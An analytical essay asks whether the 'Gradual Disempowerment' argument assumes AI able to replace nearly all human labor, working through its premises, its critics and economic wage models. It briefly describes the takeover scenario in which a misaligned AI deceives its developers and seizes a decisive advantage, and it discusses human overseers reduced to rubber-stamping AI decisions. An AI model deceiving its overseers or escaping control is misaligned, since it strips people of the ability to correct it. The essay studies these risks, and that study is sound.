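# Does the Gradual Disempowerment Argument Assume AI That Can Replace Nearly All Human Labor?

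## The gradual disempowerment argument

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in many small steps, with no single takeover. The argument that this could happen starts from the idea that people are treated well largely because economies, states and cultures depend on their work and cooperation. How capable would AI have to become to end that dependence? Is that requirement stated openly, and does the argument imply that technology has already settled the future?

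*Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, introduced the argument and coined the term. Six researchers wrote it: Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger, and David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at the AI company Anthropic. In July 2025 they presented a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at ICML, a large machine learning conference. A position paper argues for a view and need not report an experiment, so readers mainly have to examine its premises.

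Most research on catastrophic risk from AI deals with dangers other than gradual disempowerment. Some of it concerns misuse, such as using AI for cyberattacks or to make a biological weapon. Much of the rest concerns takeover, in which an AI system with goals its makers never intended deceives them, then acts abruptly to gain a decisive advantage. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which none of this happens. Capabilities improve incrementally, and AI systems do not seek power together or betray anyone. Developers may even succeed at AI alignment in the usual sense of getting each system to do what its designers intend, but Kulveit and colleagues hold that this would still not be enough to prevent disempowerment. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours likewise argues in its problem profile *Gradual disempowerment* that people may have incentives to hand over more and more control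 even if every effort to prevent scheming AI works.

Ordinary competition drives the process. A firm or ministry finds that a machine does some job better or more cheaply than a person, and hands the job over. Each handover can look sensible to whoever decides on it. The authors expect that those who refuse to reduce human involvement will eventually be replaced by those who do.

### The six claims

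Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims. The first five work as premises and the sixth as the conclusion.

1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, now mostly produce outcomes that people want. Nothing about them guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems responsive in two ways: through deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and through the systems' reliance on human labor and thought.
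3. If the systems come to rely less on human labor and thought, both of these influences weaken, and the outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do, and so make the bad outcomes worse.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can aggravate failures in the others.
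6. Therefore, if the systems drift further from what people want, especially all at once, people would likely become disempowered, which means unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way.

"Gradual Disempowerment" calls this end state an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's potential, because the loss would be worldwide and hard to reverse, and because people need a lot of land, energy and other resources to live well. People who no longer controlled those resources might be unable to feed or protect themselves, and the paper considers extinction one plausible outcome.

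The six claims describe what would follow if institutions came to need people less, but they contain no estimate of how much or how soon AI will reduce that need. Claim 4 is somewhat separate because it concerns existing harmful incentives. For example, a social media company that profits from compulsive use could pursue that profit with better tools while still employing many people.

### Explicit and implicit alignment

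The rest of the argument depends on the second claim. "Gradual Disempowerment" applies the word "alignment" to institutions as well as machines. It calls an economy or state aligned when it is highly responsive, meaning that it produces what the people under it want or need. The paper calls responsiveness *explicit* when it comes from deliberate acts and *implicit* when it follows from an institution's need for human labor and thought.

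The coffee trade has both explicit and implicit alignment. Growers, shippers and cafés respond to how customers spend their money. Explicit alignment occurs when enough customers pay extra for beans from farms that treat their workers well, and some growers change what they do in response. Implicit alignment occurs because employers need people to pick the beans, roast them and pour the coffee, so they have to offer terms that people will accept. Those workers then have wages to spend, on coffee among other things. Nobody has to vote or campaign for implicit alignment to happen.

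Now suppose machines pick, roast and pour the coffee. Customers can still influence the trade through their purchases, as long as they have money, but the trade no longer pays anyone to work in it. If the same happens across most industries, most customers lose their income too, because they earned it by working. This is why the third claim is that *both* kinds of alignment weaken. Much of explicit alignment depends on income and bargaining power that people have only because someone needs their work, so it is a less independent safeguard than it seems.

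Kulveit and colleagues think readers will tend to overlook the implicit kind, for the simple reason that nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it. They apply the idea to three systems:

- **The economy** needs people to do its work.
- **The state** needs people to pay taxes, serve in its army and offices, and cooperate with its rules.
- **Culture** needs people to make stories, art and beliefs and to pass them on.

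The *dependence premise* is the claim that institutions are responsive largely because of such needs. Duvenaud summarized it as "Life can only get so bad when you're needed" in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

"Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges that institutions have sometimes mistreated people even when they needed them. States have seized property and revoked rights, and ideologies have driven people to genocide. But the paper argues that even the worst regimes ran on human effort, which left people some influence over them and meant that a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. It argues that AI could remove this limit on how badly institutions treat people.

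Kulveit and colleagues use two figures to show how much the economy depends on people. The first is the *labor share*, the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital such as shareholders and landlords. They put it at about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) in the United States. The second is consumer spending, which they put at about 70% of GDP. The two figures overlap and should not be added together, because every dollar of GDP is income to someone and also spending by someone. People receive money through their work and influence what firms produce by spending it. If machines did the work, the payments for it would go to the machines' owners, and households that own little would lose their pay and, with it, most of their say over production.

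### How trouble spreads

An obvious objection is that people would see a slow catastrophe coming and stop it. They could use their governments to protect jobs. The fifth claim is a reply to this objection.

Suppose companies are replacing workers with AI and voters want the state to slow them down. The companies have a financial reason to fight restrictions, and growing profits to spend on lobbying officials and persuading the public that automation is good for it. If they succeed, they replace more workers, earn more, and can spend more on the next round. Once the state raises most of its revenue by taxing AI profits, it may also have less reason to care whether its citizens feel represented, much like a *rentier state*, which lives mainly on outside income such as oil revenue. If the state can also use AI to shape what citizens read and believe, they will find it harder to organise against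 any of this. People ordinarily turn to one institution for help against another, but *Gradual Disempowerment* raises the concern that, at each step, the institution they turn to will already be under the same pressure.

Elections could continue throughout. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he does not especially fear one party seizing power and keeping it. He expects politicians to win office by promising that AI will never take their voters' jobs, then find no workable way to slow automation without falling behind competitors. Voters would replace them with politicians who face the same problem. He thinks politics might even improve in the short run, because officials who take advice from AI would handle ordinary business better.

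Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow or avert the process, but they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes between relative and absolute disempowerment. People are relatively disempowered when their share of wealth and influence shrinks, although they may remain comfortable or even get richer. They are absolutely disempowered when they can no longer secure what they need to live. A retired couple with a generous public income and no influence over anything would be relatively disempowered. If the price of food and land rose beyond that income, they would be absolutely disempowered.

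Duvenaud described to Wiblin how the first might turn into the second. Early on, he said, things probably look very good for the average person, because almost every good and service gets cheaper. People might enjoy luxury apartments for a long time while a machine economy grows around them. The frightening phase comes later, after the machine economy has doubled enough times that some basic resource, perhaps land or energy, becomes scarce. People then have to compete for it with machines that can use it more productively, and those who control the economy may come to see an acre set aside for one family as a waste.

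Wiblin raised the natural objection that if people own the machines, the profits will go to people, who will end up richer and more powerful than ever. Duvenaud answered with the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but they mostly had no part in the huge new source of wealth that emerged. As he understands the history, they ended up a little poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer. Kings likewise went from owning everything to serving as figureheads. Duvenaud called this argument one of the "fuzzier" parts of the story and conceded that people might keep collecting some small rent forever.

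People who take the argument seriously differ on how likely the worst version is. Duvenaud gives a 70–80% chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks people are unlikely to survive for long once AI systems control an ever-increasing share of real resources. 80,000 Hours is more guarded, noting that people disagree about how serious the problem is and that it is uncertain what anyone could do about it.

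### The charge against the argument

By the autumn of 2026, general news outlets were covering the idea. CBS News reported in October that researchers want preparation to begin now, and quoted one who called gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem" (*The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*). Jay Chooi, who runs Robocurve, a company that evaluates robots in the workplace, told CBS News that gradual disempowerment is at the top of his list of worries. He added that many people feel powerless about it because any solution would take effort from the whole of society.

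The popular version of the argument depends less on AI replacing humans than the 2025 paper does. Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, wrote up the CBS interviews for the technology site Futurism. He began with students who already let a chatbot do their homework and people who already ask an AI to plan everything for them. He treated the replacement of workers by cheaper AI and robots as a "more extreme" form of the scenario, and said the harm does not need to be that drastic. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, similarly sees the danger in how organisations will rebuild human work around AI to make it reliable. Neither writer's argument requires AI that can do everything. In the 2025 paper, by contrast, Kulveit and colleagues attribute the loss of influence chiefly to "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal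 functions".

The gradual disempowerment argument does not depend on a leap in capability or a revolt by machines, but a slow process can still have an extreme end point. If institutions stay responsive to people until they can do without nearly everyone, the argument needs a *capability premise*: AI will become able to do nearly all the work that institutions now need people for, at competitive cost. For paid work, this means *near-total labor substitutability*, a state in which machines can do almost every task that people now earn money by doing, at equal or lower cost. This is a strong forecast about technology, and an objector can say that the word "gradual" draws attention to the pace of change and away from how much AI must eventually be able to do.

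Some sympathetic accounts state the condition openly. The Substack essay *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* by jesswhittles starts from the case in which "AI replaces almost all human work". The Future of Life Institute's interview *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover* places Duvenaud's account in a world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. The 80,000 Hours summary of Wiblin's interview goes further, attributing to the paper the thesis that AI able to do all human work "inevitably" leads to disempowerment, though the paper itself mostly uses "could" and "likely".

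The word "inevitably" introduces the other half of the charge, that the argument is a case of *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. If AI is bound to become that capable, and competition then forces everyone to use it, people seem to have little choice left. People in the industry sometimes talk this way. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who saw no future for humanity except permanent disempowerment after superintelligence, "which we cannot stop at this point". The employee was picturing rule by a benevolent AI rather than the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The objection is that they also assume the technology will arrive whatever people decide, and conclude that society must give way to it.

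## What the argument assumes AI will be able to do

When people say that AI will make workers "replaceable", they may mean that a machine can do the work, that it can do it cheaply, that employers have already handed the work over, or that the workers have no bargaining power left. The gradual disempowerment argument ends with that loss of bargaining power, but the capability premise concerns only what machines can do and what they cost. The gap is easier to see if each meaning has its own name:

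- **Capability.** A machine can do the task to the standard that the institution requires.
- **Competitive cost.** The machine can do it for no more than a person would cost, including the expense of checking its work and fixing its mistakes.
- **Replacement.** The institution actually uses the machine instead of a person.
- **Loss of leverage.** *Leverage* is the power people gain from being able to withhold something an institution needs. They have lost it over a task when threatening to stop doing that task no longer gets them anything.

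These do not always come in that order. A company can replace its telephone staff with a chatbot that does the job worse, because the chatbot costs next to nothing. Workers can also lose leverage before they are replaced. If a port's cranes could run without drivers, the drivers have little to gain by threatening to strike, even while they all still have jobs. Mowshowitz lists the option "to not be around to do the work" alongside strikes, rebellions and votes, and thinks it works only while the system has no other way to get the work done.

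### Four hard cases

The capability premise has to cover "nearly all" tasks because losing one task does little harm to people who have other tasks to move to. "Computer" used to be a job title for people who did arithmetic for observatories, insurers and engineers. Machines took over that work once they could do it more cheaply, and people can no longer gain bargaining power by refusing to do arithmetic. But the public as a whole lost no leverage, because employers still needed people for plenty of other things. For the same reason, a list of things AI can already do, however long, does not establish the premise.

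If the law required every judge to be human while AI drafted better judgments at a fraction of the cost, no judge would be replaced, and a judge could still hold up a case by refusing to sign. But a judge who had hundreds of cases a week and signed whatever the AI drafted would keep the job and lose most of its influence, and counting human judges would not reveal that loss. Mowshowitz has the same worry about human oversight in general. He asks what good it does if the overseers know that they cannot make good decisions, and that they will probably lose their jobs if they argue with the AI or slow it down.

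When clients prefer a human therapist, whether an AI can do the job depends on what the job is taken to be. An AI might relieve depression as well as a person does, but however good it becomes, it cannot provide the experience of being listened to by another human being. *A Taxonomy of Jobs Deeply Resistant to TAI Automation* (TAI is short for transformative AI) lists roles that need deep empathy among those in which people have an advantage in dealing with other people. But it also predicts that some jobs based on relaying what clients want will decline as customers get used to talking to AI directly. Kulveit and colleagues go further, listing companionship among the functions for which machines will offer a more competitive alternative. Even if clients always prefer humans, therapists have limited leverage. A strike by every therapist in a country would hurt many patients, but the state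 could still collect its taxes and pay its army.

By contrast, if a power grid can't run without a small group of technicians, they could bring the country to a halt even if machines did 99.9% of its work. That leverage would belong to the technicians rather than the public, and they might use it only to get very large salaries. Those salaries would give the grid's owner a strong reason to automate their jobs next. Lydia Nottingham calls this "endogenous automation" in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, an essay from a research hackathon on gradual disempowerment. The term means that as long as human wages remain significant, somebody can gain by eliminating them.

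The number of tasks left to people is a poor guide to how much influence they keep. The judge has little influence despite having a job, and the technicians have great influence even though almost nobody else has a job. So whether the capability premise is true or false, it doesn't settle whether people lose influence. If it is true, people could lose leverage on a large scale, but the argument needs other premises to show that they would.

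### What the paper says about capability

"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) describes AI in strong terms in several places. Its opening summary, which Kulveit and colleagues reused as the lay summary of their conference version, refers to "almost all societal functions". The paper's examples of these functions are economic labor, decision making, artistic creation and companionship. Its discussion of the economy describes AI that competes across "the full range of human cognitive tasks" and a labor share that "gradually tends toward zero".

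These phrases differ in what they require of AI. "Almost all societal functions" includes unpaid roles such as being someone's friend, and the requirement that machines be "more competitive" covers cost as well as capability. "The full range of human cognitive tasks" leaves out physical work such as plumbing, nursing and roof repair. A labor share near zero is an outcome that could come about in two ways. Machines could take over nearly all physical work as well, or their output could grow so large that whatever people still earn is a negligible part of the total. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models the second case.

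Physical work matters more to some parts of the process than to others. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher known as Davidad, who estimated in early 2025 that an irrecoverable loss of control was perhaps one to five years away but that human extinction would take 10 to 20, partly because robotics is difficult. On that view, AI that can only think is enough to take away people's influence, but the worst consequences require robots. A labor economist would probably give more weight to the bargaining power of people who work with their hands.

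Other statements in the paper appear to assume much less capable AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI that spreads "without necessarily any acute jumps in capabilities", and they do not rely on any single transformative advance. In the abstract of the conference version, they warn that "even incremental improvements in AI capabilities" can undermine human influence.

### Pace and endpoint

The modest statements and the strong ones are compatible, because "incremental" improvements could add up to AI that can replace "almost all" human labor.

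The pace of automation is a poor guide to where it will end, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an economy runs on 1,000 tasks, all initially done by people. In one version, machines take over 20 tasks every year, and after 50 years people have nothing left to do. In another, machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. That is also 20 tasks in the first year, but people still do about 364 tasks after 50 years and about 18 after 200. Both paths are incremental, and someone living through the early years could hardly tell them apart, but only the first ever reaches zero. If keeping the power grid running is among the last 18 tasks on the second path, some people still have a great deal of leverage after 200 years.

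So the capability premise is no weaker without a jump, and the process need not be slow. Mowshowitz compares "gradual" here to "slow takeoff", a term AI researchers use for a transition to superhuman AI that may still last only a handful of years. He reports that Benjamin Todd, summarizing the paper, thought disempowerment could happen over 5 to 10 years. Mowshowitz describes the endpoint as AI that is more capable and competitive than people, by a growing margin, "in essentially all domains".

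*Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that people lose nearly all their influence. The abstract's warning about incremental improvements can naturally be read as a weaker claim, that each improvement takes away a little human influence. This claim requires much less of AI and could be true of quite ordinary software. But small losses add up to the paper's conclusion only if they continue until little influence is left, and the capability premise is about whether they will continue.

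### Where the paper's chart comes from

The paper's only chart shows a simple simulation of wages as automation proceeds. The authors assumed that the share of tasks machines cannot do falls to zero within a fixed time, like the kind of path in the example above where human tasks run out.

Nottingham traces the chart to a 2024 paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who drew four such scenarios. They differ mainly in whether there is a limit to how complex a useful task can be. In the "business as usual" scenario, there is no limit. Machines become able to do harder and harder tasks, but even harder ones always remain, and people keep their share of income, at least at first. In the "baseline AGI" scenario, there is a limit because the human brain has finite computing power, so people can only do tasks up to some maximum complexity. Once machines pass that maximum, they can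 do everything people do, and labor's share of income collapses. Kulveit and his co-authors modeled their chart on this scenario. The third scenario is a faster version of the baseline. In the fourth, society reserves some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, even though machines could do them.

The baseline scenario is a reasonable choice, since it is the one in which the danger arises, but this means the chart is not evidence that the danger is coming. The simulation assumes from the start that machines will eventually do every task, so it can only show someone who doubts this what would follow if they were wrong.

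Nottingham at first found the scenario without a limit on complexity more plausible, partly because human work keeps subdividing. Many people today earn a living from narrow versions of what an earlier age would have called the work of a "scribe" or a "philosopher", which then made up less than 1% of tasks. Nottingham quotes a reply from Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2025), that new jobs are new only when described in broad terms. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems, is a recent job, but it consists of things people have long done: deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the answer, judging it and choosing whether to try again. If every new job recombines old mental operations, then an AI that can perform those operations well could do a new job on the day somebody invents it.

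This is a good argument for the capability premise, and better than anything in the chart. But it assumes that a machine that can perform each operation can also string them together reliably, which is a separate skill. It also leaves out cost, since a machine might be able to do every step of a job and still be more expensive than the person who does it now.

### Is the premise hidden?

"Gradual Disempowerment" is mostly open about how capable it assumes AI will become. The summary that many readers see first includes the phrase "almost all societal functions", and the premise appears again in the discussion of the economy. The charge of concealment is stronger against the conference abstract, where Kulveit and colleagues use the word "incremental" three times but never say how far the increments have to go. Someone who read only the abstract could reasonably conclude that fairly modest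 AI would be enough.

The premise is also missing from the six numbered claims. The third is only a conditional, and one can accept it while believing that AI will stall next year. In the lay summary, however, Kulveit and colleagues make forecasts. They write that institutions' incentives will no longer be tied to human flourishing "once" machines displace human participation, and that decision-makers "will soon face pressures" to reduce human involvement. The title of the conference version says that humanity *faces* an existential risk. The claim that people lose their influence if AI replaces nearly everyone cannot support that title alone, because the size of the risk also depends on how likely that replacement is.

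By contrast, the second sentence of Restrepo's abstract states his assumption that AGI makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. Everything after it explores what would follow, so readers know at once what he is asking them to accept. *Gradual Disempowerment* could have done the same without weakening the logic of its argument, though it would have sounded less urgent.

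*Gradual Disempowerment* states its capability premise openly but does little to defend it, probably because its first readers were unlikely to dispute it. Kulveit and colleagues announced the paper on LessWrong, a forum where many people expect AGI within years, and the sceptics in the long discussion that followed mostly attacked other parts of the argument. One of the most persistent wrote that he was "not denying that humans might all be out of work quickly", and disputed only whether the owners of AI would lose control of it. Another thought it fairly likely that most people would at some point be unable to provide much economic value. The paper has since been read well beyond LessWrong, by people who do not take the premise for granted.

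Readers have good reason to ask what capabilities the argument assumes, because different dangers from AI require very different levels of capability. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini made this point in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* in 2025. He wrote that large-scale phishing (sending fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money) needed models hardly better than those that already existed, mass surveillance needed slightly better ones, and mass unemployment needed models that were "quite a bit better". Models have improved a great deal since then, so his ranking of the harms is now more reliable than his estimates of how much better models would need to be. Mass unemployment needed the most capable AI of the harms he ranked, and the full gradual disempowerment scenario needs even more capable AI.

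Mowshowitz believes the paper states its capability premise but leaves another assumption unstated, which is that people will increasingly set up AI systems to act on their own, with no owner directing them in practice, because anyone who insists on directing them will lose to those who don't. This belongs on the list of assumptions because AI that could do every job, but only when told to, would still need someone to direct it.

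### How the authors have defended it since

When the authors have returned to the subject, they have usually started from very capable AI and argued forward from there. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin supposed that AGI at or above the human level already existed, and Duvenaud argued from that premise. Later Wiblin described machines that could do everything people do for less than it would cost to feed a person, and Duvenaud agreed. *The Guardian* gave Duvenaud's op-ed on the subject the headline "Better at everything: how AI could make human beings irrelevant", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*. Kulveit's February 2026 essay, *Post AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, starts from the arrival of AGI and criticizes economists for assuming that the world afterward will be structured much like the present one.

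In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud did defend the step from AI that can do the work to AI that can do it at a competitive cost. Comparative advantage gives economists a standard reason to doubt that even superb machines would leave people with nothing to do. A worker who is worse at everything can still be worth hiring for whatever they are least bad at, because the better worker's time is more valuable elsewhere. Duvenaud accepted this in principle, but answered that people are unreliable and that hiring them brings transaction costs, meaning the trouble of finding, instructing and supervising them. Employers do not want 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, though the law also forbids hiring them. He thinks that once machines are clearly better, putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation will look like letting a child do it on a visit to a parent's workplace.

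That answer is reasonable for surgery, where a mistake can kill someone, but weaker for work in which mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. Either way, it assumes the capability premise. The 12-year-old is a poor hire because the employer has better candidates, and a sceptic wants to know whether machines will become the better candidates in nearly every job.

The whole argument comes closest to being conditional in a LessWrong reply by one of the authors. The reply says that the paper by Kulveit and colleagues mainly argues that civilization would serve people less and less well during "a sustained period of technological unemployment", unless alignment and cooperation improved dramatically. The same author accepted that a good objection would be that events are likely to move faster than this. The reply's claim is more modest than the paper's. It depends on AI actually replacing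 workers rather than on what AI is able to do, and a sustained period of unemployment might involve replacing people in far fewer than "almost all societal functions". If this is what the authors mean, the argument requires less of AI than the paper's summary suggests, although they would then have to say how much unemployment is enough.

The follow-up post *Gradual Disempowerment Concrete Research Projects* treats the direction of AI development as something people could still change. It describes the world as "aiming for a human-replacing AI agent regime" and recommends building AI that complements people instead. One commenter objected that full automation would presumably follow quickly anyway, so such work could achieve only a short delay. The reply agreed that full automation is probably the default outcome, but argued that delaying it is worthwhile. There may be a period when AI is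 more capable than people, but people working with AI are more capable still, and prolonging that period would give people more time to do useful things. The authors' side therefore holds a slightly different position from the one its critics attack, because it expects full automation as a default and thinks the timing matters.

### The premise also helps the other side

A strong capability premise exposes the argument to an objection. If AI can do nearly everything people can do, it can presumably also forecast, negotiate and give political advice. The sceptic who granted that everyone might soon be out of work raised this objection with Kulveit and colleagues, arguing that people with highly capable AI that was properly aligned to them could simply ask it whether they were about to lose control, and what to do instead. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud called this kind of help "the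 biggest reason for hope", but gave two reasons why it might fail. Everyone can see a disaster coming and still be unable to coordinate, as happened before the First World War, and governments may keep the best systems for themselves and allow citizens only weakened versions.

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested a different defense on behalf of Kulveit and colleagues, but said it was only a guess at their view. Companies will build whatever is profitable, and the result may be AI that does most jobs superbly but is poor at messy problems with little training data. Working out how a civilization avoids gradual disempowerment could be one such problem. AI like that would take people's jobs without helping them much to keep their influence. This is possible, but it changes the argument's premise from AI that is better at everything to AI that can replace nearly everyone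 but is bad at one particular kind of thinking. That is a more specific forecast than the one in the paper.

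## When wages and labor's share of income collapse

If AI became able to do nearly all paid work, what would happen to people's incomes? Economists who model this keep track of two quantities that are easy to confuse. The wage level is what a worker earns, adjusted for prices. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to all workers together. A simple equation connects them:

wage = labor share × output per worker

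Suppose an economy produces $100,000 per worker and pays 60% of it in wages, so the average wage is $60,000. Machines then raise output to $600,000 per worker while the labor share falls to 10%. The average wage is still $60,000 and buys what it did before, but 90% of income now goes to whoever owns the machines. A labor share tending toward zero, which Kulveit and colleagues expect, therefore need not make any worker poorer. On its own it would be relative disempowerment, and absolute disempowerment would also require wages to fall or essentials to become more expensive.

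Wages and labor's share of income could diverge within a few years. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set out three scenarios for the United States up to 2030, without saying how likely any of them is. In the most extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The labor share falls from 60% to 45%, but output is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and the average wage is 9.7% higher. That average covers only people who have jobs, and unemployment is 11.9% instead of 3.8%. Total income from work is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, so nearly all of the extra output goes to owners of capital. Pay in professional, sales and office jobs is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other jobs is 34% higher, partly because the scenario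 leaves out any rapid progress in robotics.

### How labor stops being scarce

The chart in "Gradual Disempowerment" comes from a model by Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They break work down into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face, and rank them by complexity, preferably measured by the computing power a machine needs to do each task. At any moment, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, called the frontier, and none above it. The frontier rises steadily as computing improves.

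People can do every task, but capital (machines, buildings, computers) can do only the tasks below the frontier. A unit of capital gets as much done on those tasks as a unit of labor, so firms use whichever is cheaper. They have to hire people for the rest.

The economy needs all of the tasks and can't easily make up for a shortage of one with more of another. For example, unlimited diagnoses wouldn't make up for a hospital's shortage of nurses. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which the relative use of two things changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Korinek and Suh set it at 0.5 in their simulations, so if one task becomes 10% more expensive relative to the rest, firms use only about 5% less of it. Firms therefore spend more on a task when it becomes scarce, and whoever does it earns a lot.

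With an elasticity of 0.5, their production function simplifies to

Y = A ÷ [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, A is overall productivity, and Φ (phi) is the share of tasks that machines can do. Capital is spread evenly over the automated tasks and labor over the rest. The formula holds as long as each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has labor. Labor is then the scarcer input, and a unit of it earns more than a unit of capital.

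Each automated task has K/Φ units of capital, and each remaining task has L/(1 − Φ) units of labor. Labor stops being scarce when these amounts are equal, which happens when

Φ = (K/L) ÷ (1 + K/L)

Beyond this threshold, there are more workers than the remaining human tasks can usefully absorb, so some do work that machines could do just as well. Because all workers in the basic model are interchangeable, competition with machines pulls everyone's wage down to what a unit of capital earns.

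Korinek and Suh start their simulations with K = 4.6, L = 1, A = 0.5 and 60.8% of tasks automated. They chose K and the automated share to make the labor share start at a realistic 66%, so the 60.8% does not measure how much of today's work machines do. At the start, each automated task has about 7.6 units of capital and each remaining task has about 2.6 units of labor. With these amounts of capital and labor, labor stops being scarce when 4.6/5.6, or 82%, of tasks are automated.

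The following figures are calculations from the paper's formulas, with the amount of capital held fixed.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.8% (start) | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 22% |
| 82.1% (threshold) | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |
| 100% | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |

Between the start and the threshold, output rises by about 31%, the wage falls by about 64%, and income from capital roughly triples. All three then stay constant as machines become able to do the last 18% of tasks. With capital fixed, wages can therefore collapse while people are still needed for nearly a fifth of all tasks. For wages, the gradual disempowerment argument could hold with less capable AI than "Gradual Disempowerment" describes.

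Wages can also fall with little warning. In another of Korinek and Suh's examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labor and the elasticity is only 0.2. Wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85% as that share rises from 83% to 91%.

### The race between automation and capital

But when machines can do more, owning them pays better, so people build more of them. This helps workers, because labor becomes scarce again relative to machines. The threshold is 91% automation with 10 units of capital per unit of labor, and 99% with 99 units.

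Korinek and Suh prove that the wage always lies between what it would be if capital never grew and what it would be if capital adjusted instantly to each advance in automation. According to their formulas, when machines can do 99% of tasks, the wage could be as low as 0.50 or as high as about 1,130, which is 800 times the starting wage. Reaching the high figure would take about 1,900 times the economy's starting capital. But when machines can do 100% of tasks, both values are 0.50, and no amount of investment can raise the wage.

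Korinek and colleagues reran their extreme scenario for 2030 with different assumptions about how easily the economy can add capital. The average wage ended anywhere from 9% below to 30% above its level without AI, while the labor share ended between 41% and 49%. At least in this model, a falling labor share is therefore a firmer prediction than a falling wage.

Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race:

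- **Business as usual.** Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks every year, without end. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages nearly keep pace.
- **Baseline AGI.** Machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise a little at first and collapse before automation is complete. Output growth eventually reaches 18% a year.
- **Aggressive AGI.** Machines can do everything after 5 years, and wages collapse after about 3.
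- **A burst of automation.** Machines take over a large part of work within a few years, but an endless series of tasks remains that they cannot do, or that law and custom keep for people. Wages collapse early on. Around year 9 the economy has built enough capital to make labor scarce again, and wages resume their growth.

The burst complicates the arguments on both sides of the debate. Wages recover, as a sceptic would expect, but only after several years in which most people's work is worth little. The model doesn't include governments or elections, so it doesn't show whether people would still have their political influence when their wages recovered.

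Korinek and Suh consider economies in which human tasks never run out and machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining ones each year. Whether automation is fast enough to cause a collapse depends on how that percentage compares with the rate at which capital can grow once machines do almost everything, which is 18% a year with their numbers.

If machines take over less than 9% of the remaining tasks a year, wages keep growing and the labor share settles at a level above zero. Above 18%, wages fall to 0.50 and stay there, and the labor share goes to zero. Between 9% and 18%, wages grow forever while the labor share goes to zero. At 12%, for instance, wages eventually grow by 12% a year, but total output grows by 18%, so workers get rapidly richer and receive a smaller part of income every year. (The paper's statement of this result has the labor share going to one in the middle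 range. That appears to be a slip, since the proof in its appendix gives zero.)

These percentages are not safe limits for the real economy, because they shrink with the growth rate, and growth of 18% a year is far outside historical experience. If capital could grow by only 6% a year, the thresholds would be 3% and 6%.

### Bounded and unbounded tasks

The capability premise is that AI will become able to do "nearly all" the work that institutions need people for. Korinek and Suh's model shows that this wording covers two quite different futures.

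In one case, task complexity is *bounded*, as in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues chart. If the automation frontier keeps rising, it must at some date pass the most complex human task. Labor is no longer scarce after that, however much people save and invest.

In the other case, task complexity is *unbounded*, so some tasks always remain for humans, even as machines become able to do 99% of tasks, then 99.9%, and so on. Whether wages collapse depends on how fast automation advances relative to capital accumulation.

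In both futures AI ends up able to do nearly all human work, so accepting that premise doesn't commit anyone to the view that wages will collapse. Showing that they must collapse requires the stronger claim that no work will be left that AI can't do. Evidence about what AI can do today is of limited help, because the two futures can look identical until machines get close to the hardest tasks.

Taken literally, the bounded version is easier to defend. Human brains are finite, and so is any group of people, so it is hard to see how humans could do tasks of unlimited complexity. New occupations don't obviously change this. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs such as prompt engineering only recombine old mental operations, and their model relies on this because it treats the list of basic tasks as fixed. The better argument for an endless supply of human work is that people may choose to keep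 some jobs for other people, even when machines could do them.

The basic model also assumes that once machines can do a task, a unit of capital does it as well as a unit of labor, so automation never requires ten times the resources of a human worker. The model therefore excludes the possibility that AI could do a job but remain too expensive to use.

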